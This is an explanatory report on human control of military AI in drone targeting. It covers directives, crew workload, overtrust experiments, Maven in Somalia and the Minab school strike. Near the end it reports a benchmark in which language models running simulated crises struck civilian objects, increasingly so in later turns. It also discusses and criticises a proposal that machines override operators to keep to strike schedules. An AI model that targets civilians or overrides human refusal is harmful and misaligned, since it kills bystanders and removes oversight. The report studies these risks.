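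On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum aims for AI that is robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the revised directive is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 16 September Oliverio was still citing the 2023 text as the rule for operators.

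Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in 2022. Christian Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* quotes the policy's central demand for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry also requires that the people who use AI understand its outputs and have suitable training. In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive on putting its AI principles into practice. Enemark observes that both governments, by choosing the word "appropriate", reject the idea that any amount of human involvement is enough. Neither has set a numerical standard, such as a minimum time per target or a maximum number of aircraft per crew.

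### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

The American directive classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

| System | Who selects the target | Position under the 2023 directive |
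|---|---|---|
| Missile that a sensor operator guides by laser | Crew or commander | Exempt, as a manually guided munition |
| Remotely operated armed drone | Crew or commander | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that homes on a chosen target after losing its link | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Weapon that searches an area and attacks what it finds | The weapon | Autonomous, usually with an extra senior review |
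| Separate software that recommends targets | A person, using the software's output | Outside the directive |

The second row follows Human Rights Watch (2023), which treats remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous and considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the risks. In the extra review in the fourth row, senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

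The last row matters most to Reaper crews, because most of the AI that affects their work is separate software. In the Syrian helicopter attack, Maven contributed to the decision but was not a weapon. The law of armed conflict still applied to the people involved, and the Pentagon's AI principles cover its AI in general. Written British policy goes slightly further, requiring that delegating tasks to AI leave no "responsibility gap" between commanders and systems that "take decisions or make recommendations". But its firmer language about human involvement applies only to weapons.

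CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap by changing its definition of an autonomous weapon. It argues that lethal decisions are moving from the drone to the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, so software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. This definition would cover a future system that runs the whole kill chain, but it might not cover today's recommendation software, because a person still approves each strike. CSIS also suggests covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and would probably include Maven. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

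The UN talks in Geneva have a similar boundary, as they cover lethal autonomous weapons systems, for which governments have no agreed definition. A growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would still allow a crew to approve targets from a software-generated list. Governments discussed military AI more broadly in separate, informal exchanges in June 2026. A Human Rights Watch briefing for those exchanges covers AI's role in choosing targets, deciding on the level of force and weighing civilian harm.

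### Why an approval button does not prove control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge what the system recommends. She added that AI has shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

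A pilot needs enough information to reach a different answer from the software. The word "armed" in a chat message doesn't give the pilot any evidence to assess. Hurley wants systems to report their confidence, along with the sensor's type and position and the time of collection. If the crew watching the pickup knew that the label came from a single infrared pass at a shallow angle, they would know to ask for a second look from another side. But more data can also make things worse. According to Enemark, a Boeing programme director has acknowledged that the data a drone sends could overload its supervisor. A crew needs the evidence that could change the decision, including evidence against a strike.

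Enemark argues that control has to be measured in time, since an override is useful only if it comes before the harm. A satellite link can delay a remote crew by up to a few seconds, which matters when a child walks toward the aim point of a missile already in flight. Extra time does not guarantee judgment, which failed in the Uruzgan strike even though the people involved had several hours. Duray's pilot had seven seconds to fire at the motorcyclist, which is enough to check that the street is clear but not to work out who the man is, so any judgment about that had to be made beforehand.

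A crew's power to refuse a strike depends partly on what the system does when the crew doesn't respond. If the crew is too busy to answer, a system with a person in the loop holds fire, while one with a person on the loop goes ahead. The refusal also has to have some effect. If a sensor operator objects that a supposed rifle is a shovel, and the operations centre gives the target to another crew without passing on the objection, the first crew's refusal changes only who fires.

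A crew can have all three and still approve the software's recommendations without evaluating them. Its approval record provides a rough check. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a crew that has approved 200 in a row has probably approved about ten bad ones. Possible causes include automation bias and pressure from superiors.

These conditions allow a pilot to rely on someone else's assessment of the target, as pilots often do in ordinary air warfare. The young pilot who fired within ten minutes of sitting down took most of the facts on trust from the controller reading the nine-line. The controller, or the commander behind the controller, was supposed to have assessed the target, and that assessment is human judgment too. The directive refers to both commanders and operators, so several people can share the judgment. The danger with software is that nobody makes the assessment because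 each person assumes that someone earlier did.

Hurley, who flies F-15s, gives the main reply in favour of AI. Even a very good pilot becomes overloaded when he has to follow several displays and radio channels while plans change. A flight leader who trusts a wingman to deal with one group of enemy aircraft can attend to something else. Hurley thinks well-designed machines could relieve people in the same way by taking over repetitive work with large amounts of data. This is plausible for RPA crews and their analysts, given how many hours they used to spend searching empty video. But it helps judgment only if the crew can use the saved time for judgment, and a commander could instead assign the crew more aircraft.

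### Four aircraft and forty alerts

Suppose one crew supervises four armed aircraft, the software on each produces ten alerts an hour, and the crew needs ninety seconds to check an alert properly. Checking all forty alerts would take the full hour, leaving the crew no time to talk to the controller or watch for anything the software missed.

Delays begin even before checking alerts takes up the crew's whole hour, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals. The following waiting times assume that alerts arrive at random and that the crew checks them one at a time, in order.

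| Aircraft | Alerts per hour | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25% | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 30 | 75% | 135 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | Keeps growing |

If *u* is the share of the hour spent checking, the average wait is 90*u* ÷ 2(1 − *u*) seconds. With three aircraft, the crew appears to have a quarter of its time free, but the average wait is 135 seconds, so a pickup that will leave in ninety seconds will often be gone before anyone looks at it. With four, the crew never reliably catches up and will start to check faster, whatever the procedures require.

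The pilot and sensor operator could split the alerts. Each would then be busy for half the hour, but only one person would look at each target. Raising the software's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but the software would miss more of what the crew is looking for.

Sorting the alerts is more promising, and is the strongest part of Hurley's reply. Most alerts only prompt the crew to look at something, and few lead to a strike. If the crew could dismiss 36 of the 40 in ten seconds each, that would take six minutes. It could then spend eight minutes, instead of ninety seconds, on each of the four people or vehicles in real danger of attack, and still have 22 minutes left.

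This works because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A crew that wrongly dismisses a possible target may let a fighter escape, which can be serious if friendly troops are nearby, but it does not kill a bystander. Missing an alert that civilians have come near a target the crew is about to hit could kill those civilians. Such alerts have to go to the front of the queue, and no software should discard them.

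The 2023 directive does not specify how many aircraft a crew may supervise. The aircraft count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target, whether the crew supervises one or four. Someone above the crew chooses that number, and the choice largely determines whether the crew can exercise judgment.

### Augmentation instead of teaming

Hurley's paper is about how to make such choices in advance for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, so it applies to Reaper crews only by analogy. Hurley rejects the popular phrase "human-machine teaming" because a team shares responsibility. He prefers "augmentation", which he takes from the ethicist Heather Roff. In augmentation, the machine extends what a person can attend to, and the person alone remains responsible for what happens.

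He then names three variables that sustain moral agency, which he uses to mean a person's responsibility together with the power to act on it:

- **Human understanding.** The operator knows which tasks the machine may perform, how it performs them and where it tends to fail.
- **System complexity.** This covers what the machine can sense, report and physically do. A drone with better sensors and a wider range of action is more useful, but its mistakes can do more damage and its operator has more to follow.
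- **Operationally relevant conditions.** These are the facts that matter to the particular task. In a ground attack they include the direction of approach, the weather, possible GPS failure and the risk to people nearby.

The variables affect one another. A crew may understand a detector well over open desert but poorly over a market, even though the software is the same. Hurley therefore wants planners to consider all three before authorising a system for a mission.

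He also divides decisions between planners and operators. Planners should keep those whose effects go beyond the immediate fight, such as changing a strike's scheduled time, deciding how much risk of loss to accept, and deciding when aircraft may transmit. Operators should keep the purely tactical ones. For example, a drone might supply sensor data to help identify an aircraft, but only a person may declare it hostile and clear the shot. If the drone loses track of its target during an attack, the operator may need to confirm that it has found the same target again.

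Hurley suggests that where planners have withheld authority over the time of a strike, the machine should be able to override its operator to keep to the schedule. This could do harm if, for example, a bus stopped beside the target and the crew wanted to wait. The override would take away the crew's power to refuse and make it impossible for them to carry out their legal duty to suspend the attack. Planners can reasonably forbid a crew to strike early, late or somewhere else, but they should never withhold the power not to strike.

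Holding a crew responsible can also be unfair. Hurley's framework makes humans responsible by definition, even when they lack the information or time they need. He partly concedes this, writing that a badly designed system leaves its operator like a baseball batter who starts with two strikes, and that the operator should not bear that burden.

The paper draws on doctrine and earlier research and includes no experiment of its own. Some of its claims will date quickly, particularly that machines cannot infer an enemy's intent or resolve ambiguous orders. Hurley's point about accountability doesn't depend on those claims, because a machine could not be held accountable for a killing even if it recognised trucks better than any sensor operator.

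### Linking a pilot's brain to the drones

Another response to the shortage of time is to speed up the human. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, envisioned a fighter pilot directing up to five accompanying drones. Some military researchers have suggested that pilots could keep up by using brain-computer interfaces, devices on or inside the head that turn brain signals into commands and send data back to the brain. A 2020 RAND study predicted that these might become the only way for people to stay effectively involved in decisions made at machine speed.

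Enemark accepts that brain implants could have a humanitarian benefit. Signals from the brain are faster than hand movements, so a pilot might stop an attack sooner when a civilian appears. Enemark still opposes implants for two reasons, the first of which is the risk to captured pilots. An enemy could reasonably fear that a captured pilot with an implant can still call in a drone strike, and might kill the pilot or remove the device by force. Enemies might then suspect every captured pilot of having an implant. This objection is strong for fighter pilots but weak for drone crews in Nevada or Lincolnshire, who are unlikely to be captured.

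Enemark's other objection would apply in any ground station. When a pilot reads a recommendation on a screen, it is separate from the pilot's own thoughts. If the drone's AI sends data straight into the brain, the pilot may begin to feel at one with the AI, and the idea of overriding it may stop making sense. The pilot would then act faster but exercise less judgment. Enemark presents the technology as hypothetical, and nobody has tested this in combat, so his concern about lost agency rests on reasoning rather than findings.

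A brain-computer interface may also save very little time. If a crew needs ninety seconds to check an alert and spends two of them pressing buttons, a perfect interface would save eighty seconds in an hour with forty alerts. It might deliver the data faster too, but the crew would still have to weigh it.

### Deciding in advance

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from that limit in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Training can speed up quick, habitual reactions to some extent, but not slow, deliberate reasoning. Devitt proposes that commanders deliberate beforehand, when there is no rush, and write an "advance control directive" stating what an autonomous system may and may not do while people cannot intervene.

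The commander would first work with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance craft, to hold the commander's interest. Experts would explain the likely results. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the commander had authorised. Devitt holds the commander responsible only if the choice was free and informed. A commander who had been misled about the system's limits would not have truly agreed to its actions.

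Devitt's proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges that a large body of evidence has failed to link these documents to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. War is hardly more predictable than illness, but Devitt argues that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions that they are able to plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

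That answer works well for limits but less well for permissions. "Do not attack outside this box or after 14:00" leaves very little to interpret. "Attack armed men if no civilians are within fifty metres" leaves the software to decide who is armed and who is a civilian, which was the hard part of the pickup case. The commander has made a judgment about policy, but no person has yet judged whether it permits an attack on the three people by the road.

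### When nobody can call it off

A small attack drone of the kind used in Ukraine is a useful test case. Suppose the operator selects a military truck, jamming cuts the link while the drone is on its way, and the drone continues the attack on its own. CSIS describes the link as the critical weakness of today's drones, most of which fall or drift off course without it, so armies want drones that can reach the target without the link.

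Under the American definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. That person may have exercised real judgment, with a clear picture and time to think, but could no longer control the drone once the link was lost. Artillery crews have always been in a similar position, because they cannot recall a shell, and the law does not forbid artillery. But when a weapon cannot be recalled, the precautions have to come before the launch.

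How much the operator must consider beforehand depends on how long the drone flies alone. A person walks about 1.5 metres per second, so if the drone flies alone for 20 seconds, anyone within 30 metres of the truck could walk up to it. Over three minutes, the distance grows to 270 metres and the area is 81 times as large. The truck can move too, perhaps into a village. An operator can look over a small patch of road and reasonably expect it to stay empty for 20 seconds, but can't reasonably expect several streets to stay empty for three minutes.

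An advance directive suits this case better than most because it can consist almost entirely of limits. The drone might continue only if it has never lost sight of the truck, has less than 20 seconds to go and remains inside a set area. Otherwise it would turn away and come down on open ground. The Pentagon's testing rule supports this approach. It requires a weapon that cannot finish as intended to stop or request input, and a drone with no link would have to stop because it cannot request input.

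The rule against losing sight of the truck is the most important one. If the truck passes under a bridge and the guidance picks up a similar truck on the other side, the drone is attacking something no person selected. The weapon has in effect selected its own target, even if an engineer might call this a tracking error. Hurley proposes asking the operator to confirm the new track, but that is impossible without a link to the operator.

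Strict limits reduce a drone's military effectiveness. An enemy who knows that a drone aborts its attack after 20 seconds without a signal can protect its trucks by jamming from further away. A force might accept this disadvantage near a village but not over an empty trench line. It would have to set the limit before launch, while someone could still change it.

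## Relying on AI under time pressure

Limits set before launch matter most when nobody will be able to intervene. In most RPA strikes someone still can, but they might not if the AI's output supports the strike. The crew watching the pickup has ninety seconds to assess an image of three pale shapes with the label "armed". They cannot test the software in that time, so they have to decide how much weight to give its output.

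### Four reasons to follow a label

A sensor operator shows automation bias if they can make out the blade of a shovel but accept the AI's label "armed" without weighing that evidence. This is a mistake even if the label turns out to be right.

A crew can also follow the label for good reasons. If the software was right 87 times in 100 in tests on similar night footage, and nothing on the screen contradicts the label, the crew's trust is justified. Complacency sets in when the software has been right all week and the operator no longer looks closely enough to notice a shovel. A crew acts out of obedience when it thinks the label is wrong but fires because the squadron expects crews to act on labels.

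The mission log might look the same in all four cases. An investigator would have to find out what the crew saw, what they knew about the software's record and what they thought would happen if they refused. The remedies also differ, since more evidence on the screen won't help an operator who has stopped looking, nor will telling operators to look harder help a crew that expects punishment for refusing.

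Automation bias can lead to action or inaction, as Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues explain in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre. An operator makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, such as firing at the man with the shovel, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert, such as not looking for a child the software missed. Omission errors are probably harder to catch in a ground station, since nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check.

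People may over-rely on a system to save mental effort or to protect themselves from guilt. The Australian researchers call the second motive moral buffering. Whether operators really feel less responsible is a question for separate experiments.

### How much reliance is too much

Under the law of armed conflict, the duties to verify targets and to take constant care imply that a crew should rely on software only as far as its performance in the current conditions justifies, although the law has no special rule about trusting software.

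Relying too little on AI can also be a failure of care. Suppose a sensor operator is right 72% of the time about whether a person is armed, and that armed and unarmed people are equally common. Assume also that the operator and the software make errors independently, and that when they disagree, the operator switches to the software's answer 58% of the time. Students in an experiment described below switched about as often.

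| Software's accuracy | Chance that the software is right when the two disagree | Operator's accuracy after seeing the software's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 59% |
| 72% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% |

If *s* is the software's accuracy and *c* the operator's, the middle column is *s*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *s*)]. The operator's habit is the same in every row, but it lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points when the software is no better than a coin toss and raises it by 10 when the software is good. An operator who always ignored the good software would stay at 72% accuracy.

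A crew can have good reason to believe the software and still not be entitled to fire. If the operator sees a shovel and software that is 90% accurate reports a rifle, the crew should think a rifle more likely. But there is still a 22% chance that the man is holding a shovel, so the legal rule on doubt still applies. The chance that a reported rifle is a false label is even higher when few people are armed, as the figures for flagged vehicles showed.

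Suppose the operator sees a rifle and the software reports a shovel. Even if the software is right only 60% of the time, the chance that the object is a shovel is about 37%, which is reason enough to pause. A crew should therefore require greater reliability from software that favours a strike than from software that warns against one. This standard is harder to apply when friendly troops are under fire, because holding fire may also lead to deaths.

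To reason this way, a crew needs to know how accurate both they and the software are in similar conditions, and they may know neither. They can still treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, ask for another angle or tell the controller that they are unsure.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

The strongest experimental evidence of overtrust comes from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online, using a robot that gave random advice.

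In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each building was marked with a tick if it held enemies or a tilde if it held civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to identify the missing mark from memory. The robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew.

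To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. They also told participants that innocent people would die if they spared enemies, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. It agreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

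The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%. The online group started at 65.0% accuracy, changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements and fell to 41.3% in those rounds. When the robot did not disagree, people almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy over the whole test fell by roughly half as much.

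The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. This matters for RPA crews, who may receive a label as a line of text in a chat window.

Holbrook and colleagues also tried to separate trust from obedience. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it, and on a five-point scale, the online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 and their own 2.85. The researchers concluded that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had just followed it.

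It is debatable whether this counts as automation bias. Participants' only evidence against the robot was a faint memory, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. A person who believes a partner is better at a task has good reason to defer. The participants' error was in that belief, which they based on little more than the robot's description of itself. A crew that receives software without its test results is in a similar position.

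More troubling, the students who changed their answer to match the robot were no more confident afterwards, rating their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before the change and 48 after it. In a real strike, a crew that unsure should hold fire. The students did show some caution, since they were less willing to change a judgment from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

### Labels on video

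Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no such effect. In August 2024 they recruited 54 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. Each participant watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and pulled out a firearm, a camera or a phone. The right decision was to shoot anyone with a firearm and nobody else. The researchers put a correct label on some clips, a wrong one on others and none on the rest.

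The labels made no significant difference. Cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the clips were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The second group did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

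The study was too small to rule out a small effect. If every decision is treated as independent, the margin of error on the gap between correct and wrong labels is about 8 percentage points for the clear clips and 12 for the blurred ones. Labels could have misled some cadets in the blurred clips without producing a detectable difference, but an effect as large as the robot's in the American experiment would almost certainly have shown up.

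In one series of clips, many cadets shot a person holding an unusually shaped camera. For clear clips with wrong labels, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that cadets decided correctly about 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the same person held the camera. Correct labels might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the cadets ignored the labels, so correct ones did not measurably help. The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

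### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the Australian cadets had better evidence. They could watch the object itself, while the Americans had to remember a mark they had seen for less than a second. Within the American experiment, the students who deferred had also been less confident. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave it up.

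The cadets could also notice the software's mistakes. Half of the labels were wrong, and many cadets reported that they stopped trusting them after the first error. Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot was guessing. The two groups also differed in training, and the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

A real crew's situation shares features with both experiments. The shapes beside the pickup are unclear, which makes the crew more likely to defer to the software, but they can also zoom in, keep watching and ask questions. Their software will probably be right much more often than the labels in either experiment. If it is wrong one time in twenty, the crew has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing twenty correct labels in a row. A run like that encourages complacency, which neither experiment was designed to measure.

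Neither experiment varied the time available to decide. Holbrook's participants saw each picture only briefly, but could take as long as they liked to answer. Some of the Australian cadets complained that the clips were too slow and lacked urgency. A ninety-second deadline could plausibly make a crew rely more on a label, since checking it takes longer than accepting it, but these results do not show it.

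The American researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Committing to an answer first is not enough, because their participants did that in every round and still changed their minds most times the machine disagreed.

### Moral advice and language models

Neither of these experiments included a human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer more to machines than to other people. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*, with 62 US military cadets. The cadets practised command-and-control tasks for three months, 41 of them with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human. In both groups, the adviser gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats.

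The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, for a total of 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, for a total of 4 million. They chose first on their own, again after written advice to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

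After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%) changed their choice. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective.

Plain obedience seems to have played a small part. No more than 8% of the written explanations at either stage amounted to "just following" the adviser. Most cadets gave moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to bear the risks of war. Several said they distrusted a computer on moral questions, although the robot had as much influence as the human. But people may misjudge what influenced them, so these explanations can't rule out a larger role for obedience.

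The study has other limits. Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, so the second may have had more influence because of its content or its position. No group answered three times without advice, which would have shown how many people change their minds anyway. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two advisers. The task also concerned values rather than facts. A crew looking at a pickup needs to know what the people are holding, and the law already forbids deliberately attacking civilians to reduce the total number of deaths.

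Advice of that kind could in future come from a large language model, so the model's behaviour matters. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises and recorded which targets they chose. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

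Drinkall also scored the models' choices by how many civilian casualties they would risk. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. If military systems behave similarly, a short test at the start of an operation would underestimate the risk to civilians, and staff who learned to trust the system early on would rely on it most in the later stages, when its advice was worst.

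The models tested were general-purpose, without military adaptation, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted systems behave. No person received the models' advice, so the benchmark measures how bad the advice might be but not whether a crew would follow it. The benchmark is most useful as a test that a force could run on a current model before connecting it to targeting.

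### What amateurs can show about crews

None of these studies tested serving RPA crews. Ten of the 81 Australian cadets had operated a remote weapon system, and four had seen combat. Holbrook's participants were mostly civilians doing an unfamiliar memory task, which the researchers say does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

Experiments like these can still show that a tendency exists. If hundreds of ordinary people often follow a machine against their own correct judgment, even after being warned that it is fallible, a force needs a reason to think its crews would not do the same. Training and experience could be one reason. A sensor operator has spent hundreds of hours looking at infrared pictures and should feel less uncertain, and in the American experiment lower uncertainty was associated with less deference. Working in pairs and being accountable for real deaths could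 also make crews less deferential.

Other differences could make crews more likely to accept a wrong label. They work long shifts, often with several people waiting for an answer, and they usually have some reason to trust their software, unlike a robot giving random advice. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often a Reaper crew would wrongly accept a label. That would take tests with qualified crews, realistic video, a real deadline and software that makes errors at its normal rate.

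### Somalia before and after Maven

Records of actual strikes are less artificial than laboratory experiments, but it is harder to identify causes from them. Project Maven's software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), written for The Intercept with Airwars, compares the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

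| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

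The largest confounder is a change in the rules for strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths even without Maven. The looser rules also covered the last part of the "before" period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

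The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, although narrower criteria could miss covert American ones. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that attribution has become harder as more foreign forces operate in Somalia.

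The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In April 2018, for example, an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child, and a Pentagon inquiry found that those involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). That finding does not show whether software had marked the vehicle. The important comparison is between strikes that used Maven and strikes under the same rules that did not, and only the Pentagon could make it.

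Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either. They fit a more limited explanation, that software that finds more targets leads to more strikes, and more strikes kill more civilians even if each strike is carried out with as much care as before.

According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A spokesperson added that the US military is now better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. The quoted reply contains no figures on civilian harm. Palantir took over work on Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, so it was defending a later product than the software first sent to Somalia.

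### How accurate Maven is

According to Katrina Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. They also describe software from around 2017, so they don't show how well Maven performs in 2026.

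Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of making mistakes were lower there. That may have been true for the military, but a mistaken strike is no less deadly for the people it hits. A duty of care would require more human checking when software is new, rather than using it where errors attract less attention.

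No current detection rate for Maven appears to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that government and industry have become more open about the system and have released video demonstrations, but these show only selected examples. A crew needs to know how often the software misses people and how often it mislabels them, given the type of sensor, terrain and light on its mission. It needs separate rates because a single accuracy figure would hide the difference between those errors.

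American officials have occasionally confirmed that Maven was used in a particular attack. After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore's statement does not establish that a wrong label caused his death.

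### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

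The weapon was a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that Reapers do not carry. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* mentions one missile, while Bloomberg's later investigation found that two had hit the school and its grounds. No RPA crew fired the weapon or had a laser to divert it. The case still matters to crews because Maven, which the US military used throughout the war, can also supply their targets.

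The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had a website. Years before the strike, an American analyst had noted changes at the site, but the note never reached the attack's planners because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times story cited by The Decoder.

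Accounts of AI's part in the deadly school strike in Iran have changed. In March, Hegseth's office referred reporters to Central Command, which declined to comment during the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is a stronger claim than those officials made. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

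These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as designed. Software can process an outdated record as intended and still help staff attack a school. Which task the software performed remains unknown. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined intelligence feeds, matched targets in the war with the units best placed to strike them, and proposed weapons and routes.

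The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) stresses that Claude was only one part of the system. Neither report shows that software proposed the school as a target. If it did, the staff who accepted the proposal made a commission error. If the school came from an older target list and Maven only matched it with a missile, the software may mainly have sped up planning. Semafor reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. Someone might have used the time saved to compare an old satellite image with a new one.

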